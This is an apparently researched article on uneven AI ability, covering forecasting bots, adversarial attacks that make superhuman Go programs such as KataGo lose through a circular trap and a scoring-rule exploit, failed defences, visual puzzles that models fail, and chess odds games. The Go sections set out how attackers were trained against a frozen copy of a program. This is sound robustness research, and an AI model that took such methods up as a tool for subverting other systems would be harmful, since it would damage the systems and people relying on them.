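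Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the parity announcement, argues that the models rely on market prices, so when a market overreacts to news, their forecasts move with it, while a disciplined person's do not. This is an accusation of anchoring, but a market price usually carries real information, unlike the number from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. Following the market is usually sensible, and is an error only when the forecaster has good reason to think the market has overreacted. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the outcome, and the large leads it cites for professionals on Metaculus fit the 2025 seasons but neither of the 2026 ones. Its complaint that the contest questions are all short-term is harder to dismiss, because no AI system has yet had time to build a record on questions that take five years to settle.

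The contests also leave out the forecasts that decisions most depend on. Someone choosing a policy wants to know what will happen if they adopt it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared in November 2026, and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts there expected gradual improvement but still rated the systems below the top superforecasters. Causal questions are even harder. If a party tends to win elections when the economy is already sliding, its victory predicts a recession without causing one, so an accurate conditional forecast can still mislead a voter about the party's effect on the economy.

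Forecasts also measure only beliefs, which is where Bini and colleagues found models most rational. Suppose a manager asks an AI system whether a troubled project will meet its deadline, and then whether to cancel it. The system may accurately give the project a 15 percent chance of meeting the deadline, earning an excellent forecasting score, but still advise against cancelling because it is biased towards inaction or towards answering "no".

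## How a human player can beat superhuman Go programs

A forecasting score is an average over many questions, so a bot can tie with professionals and still fail badly on some kinds of question. The board game Go shows how bad such failures can be. Programs have outplayed the best people at Go for about a decade, yet researchers found a way to make the strongest programs lose games they were winning, through mistakes that a beginner might avoid. One of the researchers then learned to beat them this way without a computer's help.

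### Groups, liberties and capture

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the empty intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

A surrounded group can survive if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but can't fill either one first because a stone placed there would have no liberties. Players call a group alive if the opponent can't capture it, and dead if its owner can't save it. The game ends after two passes in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins, so losing one large group often decides the game.

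### How KataGo learns

KataGo is a free Go program created by David Wu. Its neural network takes in a board position, assigns a probability to each possible next move, and estimates each player's chance of winning. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains how the program then reads ahead to correct the network's first guesses. It tries a promising move, runs the network on the new position, tries a reply, and so on. The number of "visits" measures how much of this search it does before each move.

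Programs of this type, which follow the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, choose which move a to explore next by looking for the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N ÷ (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average chance of winning found so far after move a, P(a) is the network's initial probability for that move, N is the number of visits to the current position, n(a) is how many of those visits went to move a, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours plausible moves that the search has barely tried. A move that the network considers implausible gets few visits, so search corrects the network's mistakes only slowly when the network is confidently wrong.

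KataGo learns by playing against itself. It searches before every move, then adjusts its neural network to predict the moves that the search ranked highest and the winner of each game. The better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from. Volunteers' computers have played more than 106 million such games since November 2020, according to KataGo's training website.

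KataGo is far stronger than any person in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against it with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. He chose the handicap because, he said, "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Shin won 2–1, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Many experts had thought even one win would be a success.

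### Training an attacker on a frozen copy

In theory, self-play should remove weaknesses, because a player that keeps facing itself benefits from finding and fixing them. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested whether KataGo had come close to such a strategy.

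Researchers trained an attacker program solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The attacker started from a random network and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it read ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. For this, the researchers needed a copy of KataGo that they could run on any position, but they didn't need access to the numbers inside the network. Because a random player would lose every game and learn little, they first trained the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

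The first attacker won by exploiting the scoring rules. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, an area containing stray enemy stones does not count as territory, even where human players would agree that the stones are dead. The attacker left such stones around the board and waited for KataGo to pass, then passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo estimated with one move left that it would win by an average of 134 points, but it lost by an average of 86. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search.

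Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result was still open. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games, so they trained a new one against the patched program. Its training used as much computing as a single graphics processor does in 2,223 days, about 14 percent of what KataGo's own training had used. The new attacker won by capturing stones.

### The circular trap

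Wang and colleagues describe one of the attacker's games in detail. KataGo played Black and searched 1,600 visits per move. The attacker played so poorly at the start that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90 percent before move 10, and a strong human in its place would also have been well ahead. At move 20, the attacker started building a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards, and KataGo's stones later surrounded it.

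From move 74, the attacker began building a trap around the small group. Over more than 100 moves, it led KataGo to join its surrounding stones into a closed ring, while slowly placing its own stones around the outside. This left a few white stones in the middle, a ring of black stones around them, and more white stones around the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could easily have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere and the attacker closed the trap.

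A person can see the danger by counting liberties. The ring has no way out and its liberties are running low, but the white group inside it also has few liberties, so Black can capture that group first and make room. Wang and colleagues think that someone who has played for only a few months might find a saving move. But KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

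The ring shape itself seems to cause the misjudgement. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring without affecting which groups were alive or what the best move was. The score changed by a point at most, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it, but that shortcut can fail when a group loops back on itself. Wu suggests that because such groups are rare in self-play, the network has few chances to learn the exception and applies what works for ordinary groups. Wu adds that nobody is entirely sure why neural networks make this mistake.

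The attacker is a terrible Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it earned only a beginner's rank over more than 2,300 online games against the public. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and beginners beat the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors. A single ranking from weakest to strongest cannot represent this.

### More search, and a human attacker

If KataGo fails because its network misjudges a position, reading further ahead should help. It does, but surprisingly little:

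| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With only 50 games, the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 84 percent. Still, the attacker used just 600 visits. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already far stronger than the best human players, and ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

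The attacker also learned to set its traps further ahead. In the games it won, KataGo's last chance to escape came on average about six moves before the capture when KataGo searched less, and about eight moves before when it used ten million visits. Each extra move multiplies the number of sequences to check. Wang and colleagues took five lost games back to KataGo's last chance to win and gave it a billion visits, but it still chose a losing move every time.

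A person can carry out the same attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied records of the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone head start to compete with KataGo in normal play.

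Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a separately trained program, and other people have since used the trick against several more. Without retraining, the computer attacker won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero. It had learned to exploit KataGo, while Pelrine understood the general idea and could adapt it to another opponent. But a computer had to find the weakness first. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

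### Three attempts at a repair

The obvious remedy is to train KataGo on the positions it gets wrong. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 percent of its training games from circular positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against one new version, even when that version was limited to 32 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others against attackers trained to beat them. For the first new defence, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained an attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, whereas KataGo's convolutional network processes the board mostly through small neighbourhoods. If local processing caused the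 vulnerability, the transformer should have been safe.

None of the three defences held:

| Defended program | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Circular | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Circular | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Circular | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Circular | 56% |
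| After the nine-round arms race | 4,096 | Circular | 59% |
| After the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | Circular | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Circular | 78% |

The 91 percent result involves a new "gift" attack, which works less well as KataGo searches more. But 512 visits is still well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently to capture one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and the delay brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. A person would not offer the stones. Training this attacker took only 6 percent as much computing as training the version of KataGo it beat.

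After the arms race, KataGo was good at beating every attacker it had already faced, but it was still vulnerable to new ones. The new attacks were still circular, but the group inside the ring had a different shape or size. People barely notice such differences, but the program had to learn each variant more or less separately. The defence also weakened the program, which lost 66 percent of its games against the original KataGo when both searched 4,096 visits.

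The transformer's failure makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the main cause. The original attacker won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, despite never having played it before. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that only faces an opponent that plays the same way is unlikely to explore positions that both misjudge.

Defences have improved since then, but the evidence is weaker. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 of the original attacker's games, this design cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70 to 24 percent. However, these are old attacks, and KataGo had also learned to stop old attacks but still lost to new ones. A convincing test would train a new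 attacker against the new network.

KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient. Wu says that, thanks to the added examples, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the circular positions it used to get wrong, but considers the underlying problem unsolved. Groups can differ in size, liberties, eyes and neighbours, which makes too many combinations to cover by hand, and an attacker needs to find only one that KataGo still misjudges. So the original trick is probably much harder to use than it was in 2022, but there is no good reason to think that KataGo is safe from a new one.

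### Do people have flaws like these?

Tseng and colleagues propose calling a system "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. An amateur can avoid these traps virtually every time, so none of the defended programs meets this standard, and the circular weakness is a machine-specific flaw.

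But this only shows that people avoid the machine's mistakes. People may have comparable mistakes of their own, but nobody has been able to look for them in the same way. The circular attacker trained for the equivalent of six years on one processor, against an opponent that never learned from a loss. Nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of Shin Jin-seo, but if someone could, they might find a bizarre sequence of moves that reliably makes him blunder.

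Research on vision makes this more plausible. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to cause an error, such as a photograph of a cat with small changes that make an image classifier label it a dog. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues made alterations that fooled many vision models at once, then showed the altered images to people for less than a tenth of a second. People had to choose between two labels, and the alterations made them more likely to choose the wrong label the researchers intended. The effect was much weaker than on the models, and people had little time to look again. But the researchers had designed the images using only computer models, with no copy of a human brain to test them on. Tseng and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Veerabadran and colleagues, which found that subtle changes to images can influence human perception.

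Ordinary optical illusions are stronger evidence. They work on almost everyone for as long as people look, even when people know the trick. People can usually avoid being misled by measuring the lines with a ruler instead of trusting their eyes.

Human players can also adapt between games, whereas a released version of KataGo doesn't change, so a trick that beats it today should still work next month. In the first game of Shin's match, KataGo's second move was so unusual that it ruined a month of his preparation. He thought the move might have been about a one-point mistake, but it unsettled him and he lost. He won two days later, and again two days after that. He told reporters that before the match he had at first lost every practice game at a two-stone handicap against a similar program, then started winning some (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown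 against KataGo*).

Speed of learning matters as much as the ability to learn. Wu notes that circular groups can confuse people at first too, but a person often grasps the idea after a few examples. KataGo has needed far more examples and still misses variants.

### What a high average guarantees

Average-case and worst-case performance are different quantities. If w(o) is a program's chance of beating opponent o, and p(o) is how often it meets that opponent, then

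average performance = Σ p(o) × w(o), summed over all opponents

worst-case performance = the lowest w(o) of any opponent

Suppose a program wins 99.9 percent of its games against ordinary opponents but only 3 percent against one particular attacker. If it meets the attacker in one game out of a thousand, it wins 99.8 percent of its games overall, and hardly anyone would notice a problem. If the attacker plays every game, it wins only 3 percent. The program is equally skilled in both cases, but its win rate is lower in the second because someone else is choosing its opponents.

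Even the most talented person playing normal Go against KataGo on even terms will lose. But superhuman average strength does not guarantee good play in positions that rarely came up in training, and an opponent can deliberately steer the game towards those positions. Keeping a program private offers little protection, since attacks can carry over from one program to another.

Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and attacks on other kinds of AI system need separate testing. In some ways, though, Go should be easy to defend, because an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and the programs play much better than people. Researchers have been attacking and defending image classifiers for longer. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes a cycle in which each defence counters a particular attack but then usually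 fails against a different kind.

This means that people could have a way to beat a much more capable AI system, even if comparing their average abilities would not reveal it. But they would first have to find it, and the search that found a way to beat KataGo depended on having a copy to practise against and being able to lose as many games as necessary.

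## Visual puzzles that people solve and leading models fail

Researchers found KataGo's worst mistakes by training an attacker to look for them. Language models that accept images make surprising mistakes even without an attacker. On one test that uses photographs and short video clips, the best models answer little more than half of the questions correctly, while people answer nearly all of them.

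*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models and 20 people on 522 questions. Each question is about something a picture implies but doesn't directly show, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. The people scored 93.1 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon now leads Scale Labs' public ranking for the test with 55.4 percent. The people's score is high partly by design. The researchers discarded about 85 percent of their draft questions, often because reviewers couldn't agree on a single answer.

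Elorian, which built the test with Scale AI, published six of the questions in *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). One shows a striped flag and asks which way the wind is blowing. The wind is blowing towards the camera. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash had three tries each, and every time they answered that it was blowing from right to left. Elorian presumably chose striking examples, but shared mistakes are common in the full results too. When at least five models failed a question, typically 80 percent of them failed for the same reason. Asking a second company's model is a poor way to check the first because their errors are so correlated. Guo and colleagues attribute 53 percent of the failures to misperceiving what is visible, 41 percent to wrong inferences about what isn't, and only 5 percent to faulty logic.

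OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, which scored 71.7 percent on OpenAI's own test of image understanding, up from 47.4 percent for GPT-6, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT claims it's much better at understanding photos now*. These scores can't be compared with the 93.1 percent, which comes from a different test. TechRadar's reviewer saw little difference between the two models when asking them where holiday photographs were taken. Both said a rock arch in Biarritz, France, was in Portugal.

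The best models do much better on easier questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, some with pictures. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. The prompts come in sets of four close variants, and when a model had to answer all four correctly on every try, the average for those five fell to 85.8 percent. Across all the models, 73 percent of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text and symbols.

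### Why one look is not enough

Some visual tasks require looking back and forth. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a test of 85 items, five for each of 17 kinds of task. In one task, the solver follows a tangled rope from a marked end, keeping to the right strand at every crossing, and lists the labelled points along the way. In another, the solver looks at a fabric patch with an irregular outline and counts the other patches in the picture that match it exactly. The solver has to check each candidate against the original, and probably look again at the doubtful ones.

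A solver who looked at a puzzle once and then worked only from a written description would lose details needed to solve it. Twenty scattered dots have 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairwise relations, and a description such as "a cluster of dots at the top left" preserves almost none of them. The shapes and paths also have no convenient names, because a computer program generates them at random. An image model then redraws each puzzle to look like a photograph.

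Language models usually convert an image once into a fixed series of visual tokens, the equivalent of the word pieces they use for text. They can still draw on different tokens as they reason, so the design doesn't rule out something like a second look. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models manage it in practice:

| Solver | Items solved (of 85) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, on average | 81.7 | 96.1% |
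| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 4.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 2.4% |

All six models now have successors, so these scores describe the middle of 2026. People took about 34 seconds per item. GPT-5.5 solved two items without seeing the pictures, as many as Opus 4.8 solved with them.

None of the six models solved any item in five of the 17 kinds of task, including the rope, which suggests that the weakness isn't specific to one model. Zhang and colleagues also take it as a sign of this that the models mostly solved different items and that no item was solved by all six. That is weaker evidence, because Opus 4.8 solved only two items, so the six could have had at most two in common, and lucky guesses would also be scattered.

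The three people scored 94.1, 96.5 and 97.6 percent. If only a third of adults could score 94 percent or more, three adults picked at random would all do so just one time in 27. So the ability is probably common, though three people are too few to establish a typical adult's score. Adults did similarly well on BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills such as following lines through a maze, scoring 94.1 percent according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*.

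Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum improved its score only from 2.4 to 10.6 percent, at nearly a hundred times the cost per item. The models usually went wrong within the first step or two of tracing a path, and when counting, they missed a larger share of the objects as pictures became more crowded.

Tools helped more. When Zhang and colleagues let three models write and run their own image-processing programs, Fable 5 went from solving 3 items to solving 43. Its practical capability evidently depended heavily on which tools it was allowed to use. The programs worked best for comparing shapes, which software can crop and measure, but no model solved any puzzle that involved counting tangled loops. The models also missed errors in their programs' output. In one maze, a program treated a shadowed hedge as an open path, and the model accepted the route even after drawing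 it on the picture. Each item took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63.

### The same models in mathematics and programming

Models that misread a flag can be close to perfect at work that few people can do. This table compares models' scores on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* with their scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, or SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of long programming tasks from real software projects.

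| Model | Visual questions | Mathematics or programming |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 55.4% | 99.2% (programming) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 98% (mathematics) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.8% | 99.1% (programming) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.5% | 99.4% (programming) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0% | 83.0% (mathematics) |

The programming scores come from Scale Labs, and the mathematics scores from OpenAI and The Next Web (2026). Opus 5 has the best programming score in the table and nearly the worst visual score. Kelly and colleagues similarly contrast the elementary mistakes models make on their test with AI's recent successes, such as a gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, an international programming contest for university students.

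### What "equally intelligent" can mean

If an AI system is far better than a person at some things and far worse at others, it isn't clear what it would mean to call them equally intelligent. One option is to compare their average performance. In the invented example below, two agents try to repair a machine in four steps, and the percentages are each agent's chance of getting a step right.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
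|---|---|---|
| Understand the manual | 75% | 100% |
| Calculate the electrical load | 75% | 100% |
| Write the control program | 75% | 100% |
| Trace a cable in a photograph | 75% | 0% |
| **Average** | **75%** | **75%** |
| Finish the whole repair | 32% | 0% |
| Do ten load calculations without an error | 6% | 100% |

If success at one step doesn't affect the others, the chance of finishing the repair is the product of the chances of success at the four steps. Agent A finishes about a third of the time and Agent B never does. On a job of only calculations, B always succeeds and A almost always fails. Their averages are identical and don't predict either result.

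Help with a single step can reverse the agents' ranking. Suppose each agent gets an assistant who traces the cable correctly 95 percent of the time. Agent B now finishes 95 percent of repairs and Agent A only 40 percent. A system with uneven abilities that is useless alone can therefore be excellent in a team, if someone knows which step to give to a teammate.

The average also depends on how much each skill counts. If calculation counted double, B would average 80 percent and A would still average 75. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simpler environments more weight, but a repair job doesn't need skills in those proportions.

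A stricter option is to call a system human-level only if it matches a competent person at every skill on the list. GPT-6 Astra fails that standard because of its poor visual skills. By the time such a model's weakest skill caught up, its mathematics would be far beyond almost anyone's, so the first human-level system would already be superhuman in many ways. Depending on the definition, an argument that starts with an AI "as intelligent as a person" could be about a system that can't do some ordinary jobs or one that greatly outperforms people at others.

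### Why ability is so uneven

Researchers often call this unevenness "jagged intelligence". Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that it comes from what training data leave out. Text and pictures record what people produced, but seldom how they noticed a mistake, doubted themselves or changed their approach. They use "cognitive dark matter" to mean abilities that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, including metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), mental flexibility and social reasoning.

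In their main example, a programming task, they asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten times each, to write a web page for practising three chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models could write competent code for a board with movable pieces but often filled it with invalid positions. In one, it was White's turn while Black was already in check, which the rules don't allow. A novice programmer might struggle with the moving pieces but would at least check that the exercises worked. In longer sessions, the coding tool Claude Code kept repeating the failed approach despite feedback, although it had already loaded a chess library that could have tested the positions.

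This is good evidence that those models didn't check their work properly. Poor vision can't be the cause, because the task involved no pictures. Overconfidence about images is also consistent with poor checking. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro identified 47.4 percent of pictured things correctly, yet reported at least 95 percent confidence in over 85 percent of cases.

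It is less certain that missing data are the cause. Mineault and colleagues show that developers' benchmarks rarely test these abilities and large collections of brain recordings rarely cover them. They have not shown that supplying the data would fix the problem, and propose collecting about 500 hours of recordings as a first test. The classification of abilities they use also lists visual perception as one that AI has mastered, which is hard to reconcile with ActiveVision. But they also want to train models on records of people's eye movements, which would capture the looking back and forth that ActiveVision requires.

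The economist Joshua Gans offers a more abstract account. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines all possible questions laid out along a line. The model knows the answers at scattered points and estimates the rest from the nearest known points on either side. If those points are a and b, the expected squared error at a question x between them is

error(x) = (x − a) × (b − x) ÷ (b − a)

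The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, so questions that look alike can get answers of very different quality.

Gans compares this to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80 percent of the distance on the long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A benchmark that counted every span equally would make the bridge look safer than it is. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80 percent of the crossing is still on the longer ones. A bigger model can likewise make fewer errors while remaining just as uneven in relative terms.

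The model explains how surprising failures can occur even as averages rise, but it assumes that knowledge is scattered and so can't explain why. Relative unevenness may also stop mattering. For example, someone who accepts an experienced average of up to 6 metres should avoid the first bridge but can safely cross the second, where the average is 3.4 metres. Also, if the gaps were random, AI models from three companies would be unlikely to misread the same flag in the same way, unless their training data had the same gaps.

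An October 2026 experiment suggests how a gap might form. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small neural networks on an artificial game in which weights land in five slots. The network has to predict what kind of board comes next, which depends on the total weight in slot 1 and on earlier boards, but never on the other four totals. Tsiokos then tried to read each total from the network's internal activity with a simple classifier. The classifier recovered the slot 1 total on 97 to 98 percent of boards, but each of the other totals on only 5 to 10 percent. Before training, it had recovered those other totals on 24 to 37 percent, so training had made them harder to read. In a version of the game where the prediction depended on all five totals, the classifier recovered each on 88 to 95 percent of boards.

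The network had learned the part of addition that its task rewarded. Similarly, a model might learn to see only roughly if a rough description of the picture is enough to answer most of its training questions. This is only an analogy. Tsiokos's networks have about 40,000 adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of a leading model's, and the study covers one family of games with three training runs per condition.

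The experiment is also evidence that gaps in the data don't fully explain the errors, because a network can apparently calculate something and still fail to use it. Some of the networks learned to calculate the totals as a separate output, which their predictions didn't use. When Tsiokos fed that output into the predictions without changing the training data, the number of misread boards fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17.

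### Do these gaps close?

Later models have usually solved such puzzles, sometimes very quickly. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, places an AI system in unfamiliar game-like worlds with no instructions. People can solve them, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent.

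Part of that gain came from how the test was set up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when it also kept its earlier reasoning between moves. A model can therefore seem to lack ability partly because it lacks memory, which developers can supply. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* also notes ARC Prize's caution that the game worlds are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

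Older examples follow the same course more slowly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites GAIA, a set of questions that are simple for people. In 2023, people scored 92 percent and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15 percent, but later systems have improved substantially. The paper concludes that people's remaining advantages are real but have been shrinking "benchmark by benchmark".

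Vision has improved more slowly than mathematics or programming. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image problems that the previous year's best models had failed, but judged that they still reasoned about geometry at the level of young children. It suggested that superhuman performance might require a new architecture. Since then, scores on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* have risen quickly without an obvious change in architecture. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5 percent, Opus 5 30.5 percent and Opus 5.5 44.6 percent.

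Researchers also tend to build new tests around whatever models still get wrong, so some test will probably show a large gap between people and models for some time, even as older gaps close. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 failed it at least once in four tries. By November, the best models got nearly all of those questions right on a single try, but still didn't get them right every time.

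## Chess with missing pieces: how far skill makes up for material

Image-processing tools helped Claude Fable 5 solve many more visual puzzles, but nobody knows how much better its vision would have to be for it to do as well without them. Chess makes that kind of comparison possible. A much stronger player can start without a knight, a rook or even the queen, which chess players call giving odds. If the results then come out even, the missing piece offsets the gap in skill, so a series of such matches shows how much skill makes up for a given amount of material.

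Players count material in points: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for the queen, or 39 for a full set. (The king has no value, because losing it ends the game.) They measure skill with Elo ratings. If a player's rating is R and the opponent's is Q, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Q − R) ÷ 400))

A player who is 200 points ahead should score 76 percent, and one who is 400 points ahead should score 91 percent. The formula also works backwards. Someone who scores a share s of the available points has played at the level of

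performance rating = opponents' average rating + 400 × log10(s ÷ (1 − s))

International Masters typically have a rating of about 2400 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and grandmasters 2500 or more. Lichess, the website that hosts most games of this kind, keeps its own ratings, which tend to be higher than FIDE's.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 with pieces missing from the program's side. titotal is a casual player with an estimated FIDE rating of about 1100. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, has an estimated rating of 3549 and had one second per move. With equal material, titotal would be expected to score about one point in every 1.3 million games under the Elo formula.

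The last column below applies the performance formula to titotal's results:

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | titotal's results | Stockfish's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | Lost one | About 720 |
| Two bishops | 4 | Won two, lost two | About 1100 |
| Rook | About 50 | One draw, one win | About 1700 |
| Knight | A few | Lost all | Too few points to calculate |

By this measure, Stockfish played about 2,800 rating points worse without its queen. The figure is very rough, since titotal played few games and the formula is unreliable across such large gaps. But removing the queen clearly turned a hopeless contest into an easy one for Stockfish's opponent.

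titotal's method was to avoid obvious blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. At the start, 39 points against 30 is an advantage of 30 percent. If both sides lose all their knights and bishops, it becomes 27 against 18, or 50 percent, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to attack with.

An extra rook was much less useful than two extra bishops, although their usual values differ by only a point. A rook starts in the corner behind its own pieces and is most useful late in the game. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal material, and had usually lost most of the advantage before the rook could be used. So extra resources help only if their owner can use them in time.

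titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity's position against a superior AI to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster, where the details of the game don't matter because the amateur will lose anyway. An amateur with an extra queen can beat a program far stronger than any grandmaster, so titotal concludes that some imbalance of resources will always be too great for intelligence to overcome.

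### Playing for mistakes

Stockfish was a poor choice for this test. It looks for the move that does best against the strongest reply, which makes sense when the sides are equal. But a program that starts without its queen loses to the strongest replies whatever it does, so it should look for moves that people answer badly.

Suppose a program that is behind can choose between two moves. After a quiet move, it has a 5 percent chance of winning whatever the reply. After a trap, it has a 1 percent chance if the opponent finds the one good reply and a 60 percent chance otherwise. A program that expects the best reply compares 5 percent with 1 percent and plays the quiet move. If people find the good reply only 70 percent of the time, though, the trap is worth

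0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 60% = 18.7%

titotal suspected something like this while losing with an extra rook, and thought a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish by choosing traps to suit the opponent.

The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program with the same basic design as KataGo, built programs that do this. In ordinary chess, Leela is about as strong as Stockfish, with a rating above 3600, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report. The volunteers first used a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker. This worked well with a knight missing but poorly with larger handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* explains that Leela was especially bad without its bishops because it played as if they were still on the board.

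In 2024 the volunteers began training networks for handicap games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training games in which Leela played without a knight against a program that imitates strong human players. The new network could learn which positions such players tend to get wrong, much as the Go attackers learned which positions KataGo misjudges.

Two matches give a rough idea of how much this helped. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara, playing with an extra knight, beat the ordinary network with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December, Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, played the specialised network with the same handicap and had one win, six losses and seven draws. Based on the results in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Leela's score rose from 30 to 68 percent, though the two matches used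 different mixtures of time limits.

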